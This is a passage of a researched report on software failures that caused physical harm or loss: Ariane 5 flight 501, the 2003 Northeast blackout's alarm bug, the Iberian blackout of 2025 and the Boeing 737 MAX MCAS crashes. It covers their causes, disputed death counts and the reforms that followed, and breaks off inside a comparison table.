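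Ariane's engineers could have found the fault on the ground by feeding an inertial unit artificial acceleration signals for the planned flight while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation, but nobody ran that test. The simulations of complete flights used software stand-ins for the inertial units. The project team had first planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified and partly because the artificial signals would have been less precise. Leveson warns that after any accident it is easy to name the test that would have caught it. Her warning applies less here because the missing test would have simulated the planned flight.

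### The losses, and the deaths that never happened

The debris fell on about 12 square kilometres of swamp and savanna, and nobody died. De Dalmau and Gigou report in *Ariane-5* that it landed well within the zone the safety team had calculated, and that instruments detected no polluting gas at ground level outside the launch area. The towns of Kourou and Sinnamary were 15 and 25 kilometres away. *The fiery death of Ariane 5* (Murdin, 1996), an astronomer's eyewitness account, describes fragments landing within 500 metres of the launch team, who were in a bunker under three metres of concrete. Spectators three kilometres from the pad put on gas masks and left by bus.

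Pelliccione, Muccini and colleagues (2010), in *An Introduction to Software Engineering and Fault Tolerance*, write that "People were killed" in the loss of flight 501, though nobody was. They also call the rocket a shuttle. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) wrongly says the inquiry board reported in two weeks, and gives the Therac-25 six deaths, twice what the case records support. Even ESA (2023) says range safety officers destroyed the rocket, although the board found that the destruction was automatic. Murdin explains that the safety officer sent a destruct command by hand at almost the same moment and thought it had destroyed the rocket, and ESA at first announced that it had. A death count compiled from summaries like these would wrongly include flight 501.

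Estimates of the financial loss differ partly because they cover different things. Wilkie (1996), in *Bang! went $7bn research, pounds 500m in kit, 10 years' work*, put the rocket and its payload at around £500 million, or about $760 million at the article's exchange rate, none of it insured. Two reports in the magazine Flight International valued the satellites alone, one at $400 million and the other at $500 million. ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) estimated the cost to the rocket programme at 288 million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro. Wilkie's figure comes closest to the value of what was destroyed, though it is a round number from the day of the accident.

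No one died, because the rocket carried no crew and the ground beneath it had been cleared. Less than four months earlier, a Chinese Long March 3B had veered off course after lift-off and hit a hillside near its launch site, killing at least six people. Ariane 5 was originally designed for crewed flight, Murdin notes, and the same fault would have endangered any astronauts aboard. Launch sites still plan for rockets that stray. *Neutralisation protocol* (Montero Garcia, 2026) describes the team that tracks each Ariane 6 and can have it destroyed to protect people below.

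Flight 501 is therefore good evidence of how a software fault can wreck a machine, but not of how many people such a fault would kill in a hospital or an airliner. It also shows little about how human operators would respond, since the rocket broke up about two seconds after its guidance failed. And because it was a maiden flight, which one Cluster researcher told Wilkie no commercial insurer would insure, it is a poor guide to how often established systems fail.

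### The board's recommendations

The board made 14 recommendations. It said that the alignment routine should be switched off immediately after lift-off, and that no software should run in flight unless it is needed. Sensors should never stop sending their best available data. The board also wanted engineers to test the complete system with as much real equipment as possible, include trajectory data in specifications, and check the range of every variable. Reviews should include outsiders, who should examine the substance of arguments and not just confirm that checks had been done.

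The project had treated software as correct until something showed it to be at fault, but the board wanted engineers to assume it was faulty until the best available methods showed it to be correct.

ESA and CNES accepted every recommendation. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), one correction was to stop shutting down the processor when it detected a fault. De Dalmau and Gigou explain that the project had previously treated the software inside a piece of equipment as part of the hardware and had not studied it in the same detail. After the failure, the main industrial contractor became "software architect", responsible for how all the programs worked together.

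Leveson thinks the board did little to examine the organisation. Its report did not cover who was responsible for safety, what kinds of review the project had held, or why those reviews had missed the fault. The only hint of organisational problems was in the last recommendation, which called for clearer authority among the partners.

The second Ariane 5 flew on 30 October 1997, 16 months after the first. Its main engine shut down slightly early, as FlightGlobal's *Success of Ariane 5 buoys Europe despite low orbit* reported, but the flight restored confidence in the programme. ESA approved 214 million ECU to replace the Cluster satellites. Aviation Week's *ESA will rebuild Cluster launch it on two Russian rockets* reported that ESA chose to launch the new ones on Soyuz.

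## Reconstructing the 2003 Northeast blackout

The software that failed in an Ohio control room on 14 August 2003 was meant to alert power grid operators to trouble, and it stopped working without their noticing. It did not command any equipment, unlike the software in the Therac-25 and Ariane 5, which did damage by giving a machine the wrong command. Less than two hours after the Ohio software failed, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost electricity. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

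The American and Canadian governments ordered a joint investigation the next day. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) draws on telephone recordings from the control rooms, equipment records and computer models of the grid. Three months later, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's operating rules, published *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, which covers the same events but is stricter about what counts as a cause.

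### What the operators relied on

FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron, ran its grid with an energy management system, a group of computers that gathered readings from power stations and substations. Operators could not watch all those readings at once, so an alarm function alerted them when a switch changed position, or when a voltage or power flow crossed a preset limit. The Task Force compares these alarms to the "door open" and "low fuel" warnings in a car.

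A state estimator combines the available instrument readings with a mathematical model of the network to calculate the voltages and flows everywhere, including where nothing measures them. For example, if 100 megawatts (MW) enter a junction and 60 leave on one line, the only other line must be carrying about 40, even if it has no meter. The method depends on an accurate model. If the model includes a line that is out of service, the readings will not fit and the estimator may find no solution.

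Operators use the results for contingency analysis, which calculates what would overload if one more line or power station failed. NERC's rules required utilities to keep their grids able to survive any single failure of this kind. FirstEnergy had the tools for this analysis, but nobody there used them that afternoon. The Midwest ISO (MISO), the region's reliability coordinator, had its own state estimator.

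### From the first failure to the cascade

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit on Lake Erie, shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm function stops |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05:41 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree and disconnects |
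| 15:32:03 | The Hanna–Juniper line hits a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41:35 | The Star–South Canton line hits a tree and disconnects for good |
| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the cascade begins |
| 16:12 | The north-eastern grid has broken into separate islands |

All four lines carried 345 kilovolts. The first three failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. All three were within their emergency ratings at the time, and Harding–Chamberlin was at only 44% of its rating. The company cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry, but a study for the Task Force concluded that normal practice needed significant improvement.

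Each time a line disconnected, its power moved to the remaining lines. After the third loss, much of it moved to a network of smaller lines, which overheated and sagged. Sixteen of those failed, which pushed still more power onto the Sammis–Star line. Its protective equipment disconnected it because high current and low voltage together resembled a short circuit. From then on, automatic equipment disconnected lines and generators across the region faster than anyone could intervene.

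### How the alarms failed

GE Energy, which made FirstEnergy's energy management system, took about eight weeks to find the fault. In The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), GE manager Mike Unum describes a search through about a million lines of alarm code. The fault was a race condition in which a coding error allowed two processes to write to a shared block of data at once. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The fault could occur only within a window of a few milliseconds, and the team could reproduce the crash only by adding delays to the program.

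Unum said the system had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. That was ten times the 300,000 hours that the lowest level of the international safety standard requires. But if 100 utilities each ran one copy around the clock, they would log 876,000 hours a year, and a fault that appeared once in three million hours would occur at one of them about every three and a half years.

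The figure also covers only this one fault. Alarms had failed at FirstEnergy before, and one employee told investigators that such failures were not unusual. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, told The Register that manufacturers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on making software reliable.

While the alarm program looped, unprocessed data piled up behind it, which probably contributed to the server's failure at 14:41. The system then automatically moved all the server's programs to the backup, including the alarm program in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. This differed from Ariane 5, where the second unit failed because it ran the same code on the same data as the first.

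Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Diagnostic checks showed every program running, so the staff thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They had not told the operators about the failures and did not ask them whether the alarms were working. The alarms recovered only after a full system shutdown and restart early the next morning.

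### The effect of missing information

The operators could not tell whether the alarm system had failed or just had no alarms to report. Most of the energy management system was still collecting accurate data, so operators who knew about the failure could have searched the displays by hand. FirstEnergy had no mechanism to detect that the alarm program had stopped. A simple separate program could have checked for a test alarm every minute and sounded a buzzer if none arrived. The buzzer would have gone off by about 14:16.

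The missing alarms also led people to dismiss accurate information. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility American Electric Power (AEP) telephoned FirstEnergy to say that the Star–South Canton line had briefly disconnected. The line had touched the tree for the first time, but FirstEnergy had no record of the disconnection. AEP called again at 15:19 after its own equipment confirmed the event, and the FirstEnergy operator said he had no alarms and saw no problem. A minute later AEP dismissed its own correct readings as a "fluke".

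Other warnings reached the control room over the next half hour, including calls from a nuclear power station about voltage spikes. The operators began to suspect trouble but thought it was on somebody else's grid. At 15:42 one of them told the computer staff that they had "got something seriously sick". By then, about 90 minutes had passed without a new alarm. NERC notes that operators would normally have expected scores of routine alarms in that time.

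Software that hides information does harm only if something else goes wrong at the same time. Suppose a control room's alarms are down without anyone knowing for one hour in 1,000, and its grid is in danger for one hour in 1,000. If the two are independent, they will coincide on average for one hour in a million, or about one hour every 114 years. Across 100 such control rooms, they will coincide for nearly an hour a year. Finding alarm failures twice as fast would halve that figure, even if the software failed just as often.

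### The regional coordinator's separate trouble

MISO could have warned FirstEnergy, but its state estimator had been having problems since 12:15 because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model and had a good solution by 13:00. While troubleshooting, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

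MISO discovered the mistake at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again. A tree had disconnected a line in southern Ohio at 14:02, and MISO's model did not reflect the loss because the line was in the territory of another coordinator, PJM. A MISO operator wrongly told the engineer that the line was in service, and they did not check with PJM until 15:29. The contingency analysis finally worked at 15:41, just as FirstEnergy lost its third line, and the tools returned to full automatic operation two minutes before the cascade.

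The two safeguards failed independently, so this was not a common-mode failure. A coding error stopped the alarms, whereas MISO's trouble came from a forgotten setting and missing data links in a system that MISO still considered under development. Neither safeguard was working when FirstEnergy's first line failed.

### What working alarms could have changed

Sammis–Star failed an hour and 16 seconds after Harding–Chamberlin, but operators had less time than that to act usefully. After Harding–Chamberlin failed, FirstEnergy's grid could no longer safely withstand another major loss, and NERC's rules gave the company 30 minutes to correct this. Operators with working alarms would have had 26 minutes before the second line failed and 36 before the third.

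Their best option was load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to protect the rest. The Task Force modelled cutting 500 MW, about 4% of FirstEnergy's total demand, around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. This would have raised the voltage at the Star substation from 91.7% to 95.6% of its normal level, just above the 95% minimum. It might not have kept the Star–South Canton line in service, since that line had already touched a tree, but in the model the Sammis–Star line stayed in service.

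After the third line failed, the operators would have had to cut 1,500 MW, or about 12% of demand. The Task Force concludes that a cut of this size at any time before 16:05:57 could have prevented the blackout, but it also warns that it may already have been too late by 15:46. Either way, because of the alarm failure, the operators missed the period when a small cut would probably have been enough.

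It is less certain that FirstEnergy's operators would have shed the load. They could disconnect only a few customers by remote control, and the company had no automatic load shedding. They had never dealt with a major disturbance or trained for one on a simulator. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but the operators did not declare an emergency or shed any load in the next 20 minutes. By then they were piecing together an hour of missed events, so their inaction is only a rough guide to how they would have handled a single lost line at 15:05.

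NERC suggests another option, switching Harding–Chamberlin back on as an emergency measure. The Task Force thought this unlikely to succeed because the tree was still in the way.

The blackout therefore belongs in the reference class as a probable case. Working alarms would have given the operators time to prevent it, but a person would still have had to decide to cut power to thousands of customers on a hot afternoon.

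### A software fault or an organisational one

NERC attributes the blackout to nine causes, all of them things that people or organisations did or failed to do. For example, FirstEnergy had no way to detect an alarm failure, its computer staff did not tell the operators that the alarms had failed, and it did not control its trees. NERC considers each cause necessary, meaning that the blackout might not have happened without it. It does not accept the bug itself as a cause. It writes that the causes "did not result from inanimate events", and gives "the alarm processor failed" as an example of such an event.

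FirstEnergy's history supports this view. Its alarms had failed before without causing a blackout, which suggests that the bug would have done little harm if the lines had stayed up. NERC also calculates that, with the trees properly cleared, the chance of losing those three lines within about half an hour in calm weather would have been extremely small.

But NERC's list leaves out the coding error, which was also a mistake made by people in an organisation, GE. NERC also had a stake in the question, since utilities had broken rules that it wrote, although its report criticises its own system for checking compliance. The bug and the management failures were both necessary for the blackout, and NERC's choice of causes mainly reflects what it thought the industry could correct. Its account implies that forecasters cannot predict how often such accidents happen by counting bugs alone, because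 the condition of the equipment and the training of the staff also matter.

### What changed afterwards

The Task Force's first recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. The US Congress authorized such rules in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. They covered tree clearance near major lines, for which NERC had no standard in 2003.

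Earlier blackouts gave some reason to require utilities to follow recommendations rather than rely on them to do so voluntarily. NERC found that the 2003 blackout involved weaknesses that investigators had already identified after previous blackouts, including overgrown trees, poor training and a lack of tools for seeing the state of the whole grid. NERC and some of its regional bodies had not systematically tracked whether utilities acted on the earlier recommendations.

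GE sent a patch to more than 100 utilities in the autumn of 2003. Thirteen of the Task Force's 46 recommendations concerned protection against intruders, although no attacker played a part in the blackout. Joe Weiss, a consultant who had helped write NERC's security standards, defended that emphasis to The Register, saying that a software failure with such consequences was very rare and other problems were more likely.

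### Six deaths or ninety

New York City's health department attributed six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage*. Anderson and Bell's *Lights Out* puts the city's death toll at about 90.

The department counted deaths that it could individually connect to the blackout. Anderson and Bell estimated *excess deaths*, the number above what would be expected on ordinary days. They modelled daily deaths in the city from 1987 to 2005, allowing for the weather, the season, the day of the week and long-term trends, and compared the two days of the blackout with the model. Deaths were 28% higher than expected, which implies about 410 deaths over the two days instead of about 320.

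Accidents accounted for only 12 of the extra deaths. Another 38 were from heart and circulatory conditions, three from respiratory problems and 37 from other illnesses. Most of the deaths would have looked ordinary individually. If a man with heart disease has a heart attack after climbing 20 flights of stairs because the lifts have stopped, his death certificate may not mention the power cut. The blackout also closed pharmacies, slowed ambulances and disabled medical equipment in people's homes. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review that discusses the study, reports that people aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable.

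The estimate of 90 deaths is uncertain. For deaths other than accidents, the 95% confidence interval is an increase of 11.7% to 40.5%, or roughly 36 to 125 deaths. Anderson and Bell found that the death rate stayed slightly high for the rest of August. It should have dipped soon after the blackout if the blackout had only hastened the deaths of people who were about to die anyway. Their estimate covers only New York City, which had about 8 million of the 50 million people affected.

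The blackout belongs in the lowest tier of severity if we count only named deaths. If we count excess deaths, it belongs in the middle tier, which covers accidents that killed at least 10 people, and the top of the range would put it in the highest tier. The tolls for radiotherapy accidents count identified patients, so the six named deaths are the consistent figure for comparison. Anyone forecasting deaths from an AI-caused shutdown of infrastructure should state which method the forecast uses, because the choice changes the total fifteenfold in this case.

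### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power after rising voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more of them. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, finds no single cause and lists no software fault in its summary of root causes. A Spanish government inquiry found no evidence of a cyberattack, according to La Moncloa's *Council of Ministers* (2025). Automatic equipment contributed, since some generators had protection settings that disconnected them too early, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains, but on these findings the blackout does not count as a software accident.

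The death counts differed as widely as those in New York. Spanish officials confirmed seven deaths, while the multi-country study *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* puts the total at about 167. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated 147 excess deaths over three days. Their confidence interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so they could not rule out zero excess deaths in the population as a whole. The evidence was stronger for people aged 65 to 84, with an estimated 94 excess deaths and an interval of 63 to 125.

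## Reconstructing the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Unlike the alarm software in Ohio, which did harm by going silent, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX did harm through the commands it issued. The airliner entered service in May 2017. Its software correctly followed a faulty specification when it repeatedly pushed the nose down on two flights that crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

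Most of the evidence on how the aircraft was approved comes from two reviews. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), focuses on the engineering. The JATR's members came from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States and commissioned the review.

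### Why MCAS existed

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing decided to modify its existing 737 because it thought it had no time to design a new aircraft. The 737 dates from 1967 and sits low. On the previous generation, the 737 NG, the engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward.

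This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The regulations require the pilot's control column to resist smoothly as the angle rises, but on the MAX the resistance slackened in a tight, high-speed test turn. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, and when these did not solve the problem, it turned to software. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the software was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

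The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the wing flaps were up, a pilot was flying by hand and a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A pilot who pulls back on the column moves only the elevators, smaller surfaces hinged to the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is tilted far enough, it can overpower the elevators.

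Pilots could move the stabiliser back with electric trim switches on the column. This interrupted MCAS but also reset it. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The MAX may not have needed MCAS to be safe. In a simulator session with MCAS off, the JATR team found no unsafe conditions in high-speed turns. At low speeds, the team could not rule out that MCAS and related functions served as stall protection.

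### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for extreme manoeuvres at high speed. It could act only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition, so MCAS could now act at 1g, the load of ordinary flight.

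Boeing analysed the effects of failures using Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not revise its safety assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. The JATR team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

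The assessment also relied on a questionable calculation. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. To meet that target, the company multiplied the chance of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in an outlying part of its flight range at the time. This allowed the failure itself to be as common as 1 in 10,000. The JATR team noted that this was not standard industry practice. The calculation makes sense only if the failure is much less dangerous in normal flight, but both accident crews encountered it in an ordinary climb.

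### One sensor

Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one on any given flight, so a single bad reading could set it off. Bad readings were foreseeable because the sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment hit them. The House committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted.

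Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the KC-46, its refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the column.

The rules for modified aircraft made the weakness easier to miss. They require a manufacturer to assess each change and the areas it affects. The sensors had not changed since the 737 NG, and MCAS did not affect them, but it made a bad reading from them far more dangerous. The Ariane 5 failure also involved an old component in a new design, though there the old component was software, used on a new flight path.

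Some of Boeing's engineers noticed the danger. In December 2015 one asked in an email, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately", which was not true of the aircraft Boeing delivered.

### Four seconds

Boeing relied mainly on the pilot to counter a false activation, and assumed that the pilot would recognise the problem within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move just over 1 degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could correct. The full 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds, so if a pilot needed ten seconds to respond, the stabiliser would already have moved the full amount.

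The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The three-second part dates to at least 1968. The JATR team found no studies supporting the guidance, but it did find a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

Boeing had its own contrary evidence. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots, helped by a colleague, dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that the company had told the FAA, though no rule specifically required it to.

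A false reading would also produce several other warnings at once, including a shaking control column and wrong airspeed and altitude displays. Boeing's simulator tests of a false activation did not include these warnings.

After a test pilot found MCAS working against him in June 2016, Boeing's engineers and pilots concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one. They also assumed that the crew would fully correct each activation before the next. But if MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot moves it back only 2, it is 5 degrees out of position after ten rounds, the same as after two uncorrected activations. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that two uncorrected activations made the control column too heavy to move.

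### What Boeing left out of the manuals

Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. At a 2013 meeting about MCAS, employees worried that presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. That was technically accurate, though MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than the original system did.

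On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the more powerful version, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, naming it and describing it as a new system. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive at the time, testified that the manuals were meant to contain only what pilots would find useful. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, and says it is hard to know whether the omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement. The JATR team found that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with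 each other.

The FAA was also poorly placed to put the scattered information together. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in that part of Boeing, and the FAA office overseeing them had 45.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised what the stabiliser was doing and told the crew to disconnect its electric motor with two cutout switches. They flew on safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches.

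The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft, operating as flight 610. An alert that should have told them the two sensors disagreed was not working. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes while they tried to keep the nose up. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. The ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737* records that all 189 people on board died. A diver also died during the recovery.

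According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Indonesia's final report lists nine contributing factors. The report does not blame Boeing alone, and Euronews (2019) describes its findings as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. A summary of the investigators' report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), gives the immediate cause as a faulty sensor that was the only source of data for a system the pilots had not heard of.

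### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX with no known technical problems took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Ethiopia's transport ministry said the left sensor failed immediately after take-off (ENA, 2022). MCAS activated four times.

This crew had guidance issued after the Lion Air crash and used the cutout switches. But the stabiliser was already out of position, and because the switches had disconnected its motor, it had to be moved with a hand-turned wheel. The wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft's speed rises, and the pilots could not turn it. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

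Ethiopia's final report blamed repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. In an unusual step, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) published comments that Ethiopia had left out of the report, and it later said that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). French investigators agreed, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some participants thought the pilots' performance had played a greater part in the sequence of events than the design and certification mistakes.

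The software was a cause of both crashes, even though better flying might have saved the aircraft. Three crews are known to have faced false MCAS activations, and the only one that survived had an extra pilot to help. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that none of the three responded as Boeing had assumed. Without MCAS, a bad sensor would have left the pilots with false warnings and an aircraft they could still control. Both crashes therefore meet the test of necessary contribution, and each belongs in the highest severity tier, for accidents with at least 100 deaths.

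### Software that met its specification

To test the MCAS code, an engineer would enter the conditions the specification gives for activation, which are a high angle of attack with the flaps up and the autopilot off. The code would pass because it moves the stabiliser nose-down by the specified amount. On both accident flights the computer received this kind of input and gave the specified response, but the angle-of-attack reading was false. The test cannot reveal a false reading because the specification did not require the program to check for one.

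The official findings support this view. The two main faults that the FAA (2021) identified in MCAS were both design decisions. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and its reset let it issue repeated commands. The JATR team warned that unless engineers first list all the hazards, testing against requirements may miss failures that cascade between systems.

Boeing's repair supports this conclusion, because it added new requirements rather than correcting code that had failed to meet the old ones. Boeing said that MCAS would now act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than the pilots could counter with the column. The tanker version of MCAS already had similar protections.

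Boeing required that MCAS "not interfere with dive recovery" and have no "objectionable interaction" with the pilots' control of the aircraft. The House committee concluded that MCAS violated both requirements. So the software met the detailed rules for when and how far to move the stabiliser, but not the broader goals those rules were supposed to serve. A test against the broader goals could have exposed the fault, but only if it included a failed sensor, all the resulting alarms and pilots who did not know what was coming. Inspecting the code could not replace such a test, because the test has to include the aircraft and its crew.

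The Therac-25's faults differed in this respect, because its program skipped checks that its programmer had meant it to make. Like the 737 MAX, though, it relied on software without an adequate independent safeguard.

### The FAA's estimate between the crashes

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin eight days after the Lion Air crash, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, 7 November 2018. The directive told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Neither document mentioned MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines on 10 November, after some of them had asked for more information.

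In December the FAA used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology to estimate that leaving the software unchanged would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. This method multiplies the expected rate of the triggering failure, the amount the fleet will fly, and the share of crews that will fail to recover. The FAA assumed that the fleet would eventually number 4,800 aircraft and have a life of up to 45 years, and that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds.

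The estimate of 15 crashes in 45 years averages one every three years. But fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service in early 2019, about a twelfth of the assumed fleet. At the same risk per aircraft, a fleet that size would have one crash about every 36 years. The chance of a crash in the roughly 14 weeks between the estimate and the Ethiopian crash would have been less than 1%.

This helps explain why the aircraft kept flying. The lifetime risk was unacceptable, so Boeing had to change the software, but the risk over the few months the change would take looked small. The FAA relied on its directive to protect passengers in the meantime. The House committee was more critical, and titled its discussion of the analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

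The weakest input to the forecast was the pilots' success rate. If 1 crew in 10 failed instead of 1 in 100, the forecast would rise tenfold, to 150 crashes. By December two crews had faced the problem and one had lost its aircraft. Neither had seen the directive, so their record was not a fair measure of how well it would work, but it gave little support for a failure rate of 1%. The FAA had repeated Boeing's mistake of assuming, without good evidence, that pilots would respond reliably.

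The rules did not require the FAA to act either. In a February 2019 draft of its internal review of MCAS, the agency noted gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but identified no breach of the regulations.

### Grounding, reform and prosecution

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and later than every other aviation authority. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24, while Boeing and regulators made changes to the aircraft.

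Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chair, said in September 2020 that he would soon propose changes to how the FAA certifies aircraft, according to Raw Story's *US House probe of 737 MAX finds 'disturbing pattern' of Boeing failures* (2020). Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December. The act requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. It gives the FAA a say in which company employees may certify aircraft on its behalf, and limits what it can delegate to them when a design is new or unusual. It also orders a review of the assumptions about how quickly pilots respond.

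These provisions address much of what went wrong with MCAS, but they depend on someone recognising that a feature is critical or new. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because the tanker already had it.

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to defer prosecution, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022.

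Prosecutors said in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Texas rejected the plea deal that December. In 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he doubted that this served the public interest, and Boeing was left with no criminal conviction over the crashes. Relatives of the victims asked an appeals court to revive the case.

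## Comparing the cases: how a software fault becomes physical harm

The 737 MAX crashes killed more than 100 times as many people as the Therac-25, and the loss of Ariane 5 killed nobody. The type of programming mistake explains little of this difference. The four cases also differed in what the software controlled, who was exposed and what else could have stopped the harm.

| Case | Kind of fault | Physical power commanded or concealed | Missing independent barrier | What operators could see | Time the fault lay latent | Harmful events before the fix | Deaths and damage |
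|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Race condition; counter rollover | Commanded a beam with about 100 times the current meant for electron treatment | Hardware interlock between beam and turntable | "Malfunction 54" and a very low dose reading | Over 3 years from release to the Tyler accidents | 6 overdoses | 3 deaths |
| Ariane 5 | Unprotected number conversion; rule to shut down on any error | Commanded the engine nozzles at 857 km/h | Backup unit without the same fault | No crew aboard | Harmless on 57 Ariane 4 launches; 29 seconds after lift-off on Ariane 5 | 1 lost rocket | No deaths; about £500 million |
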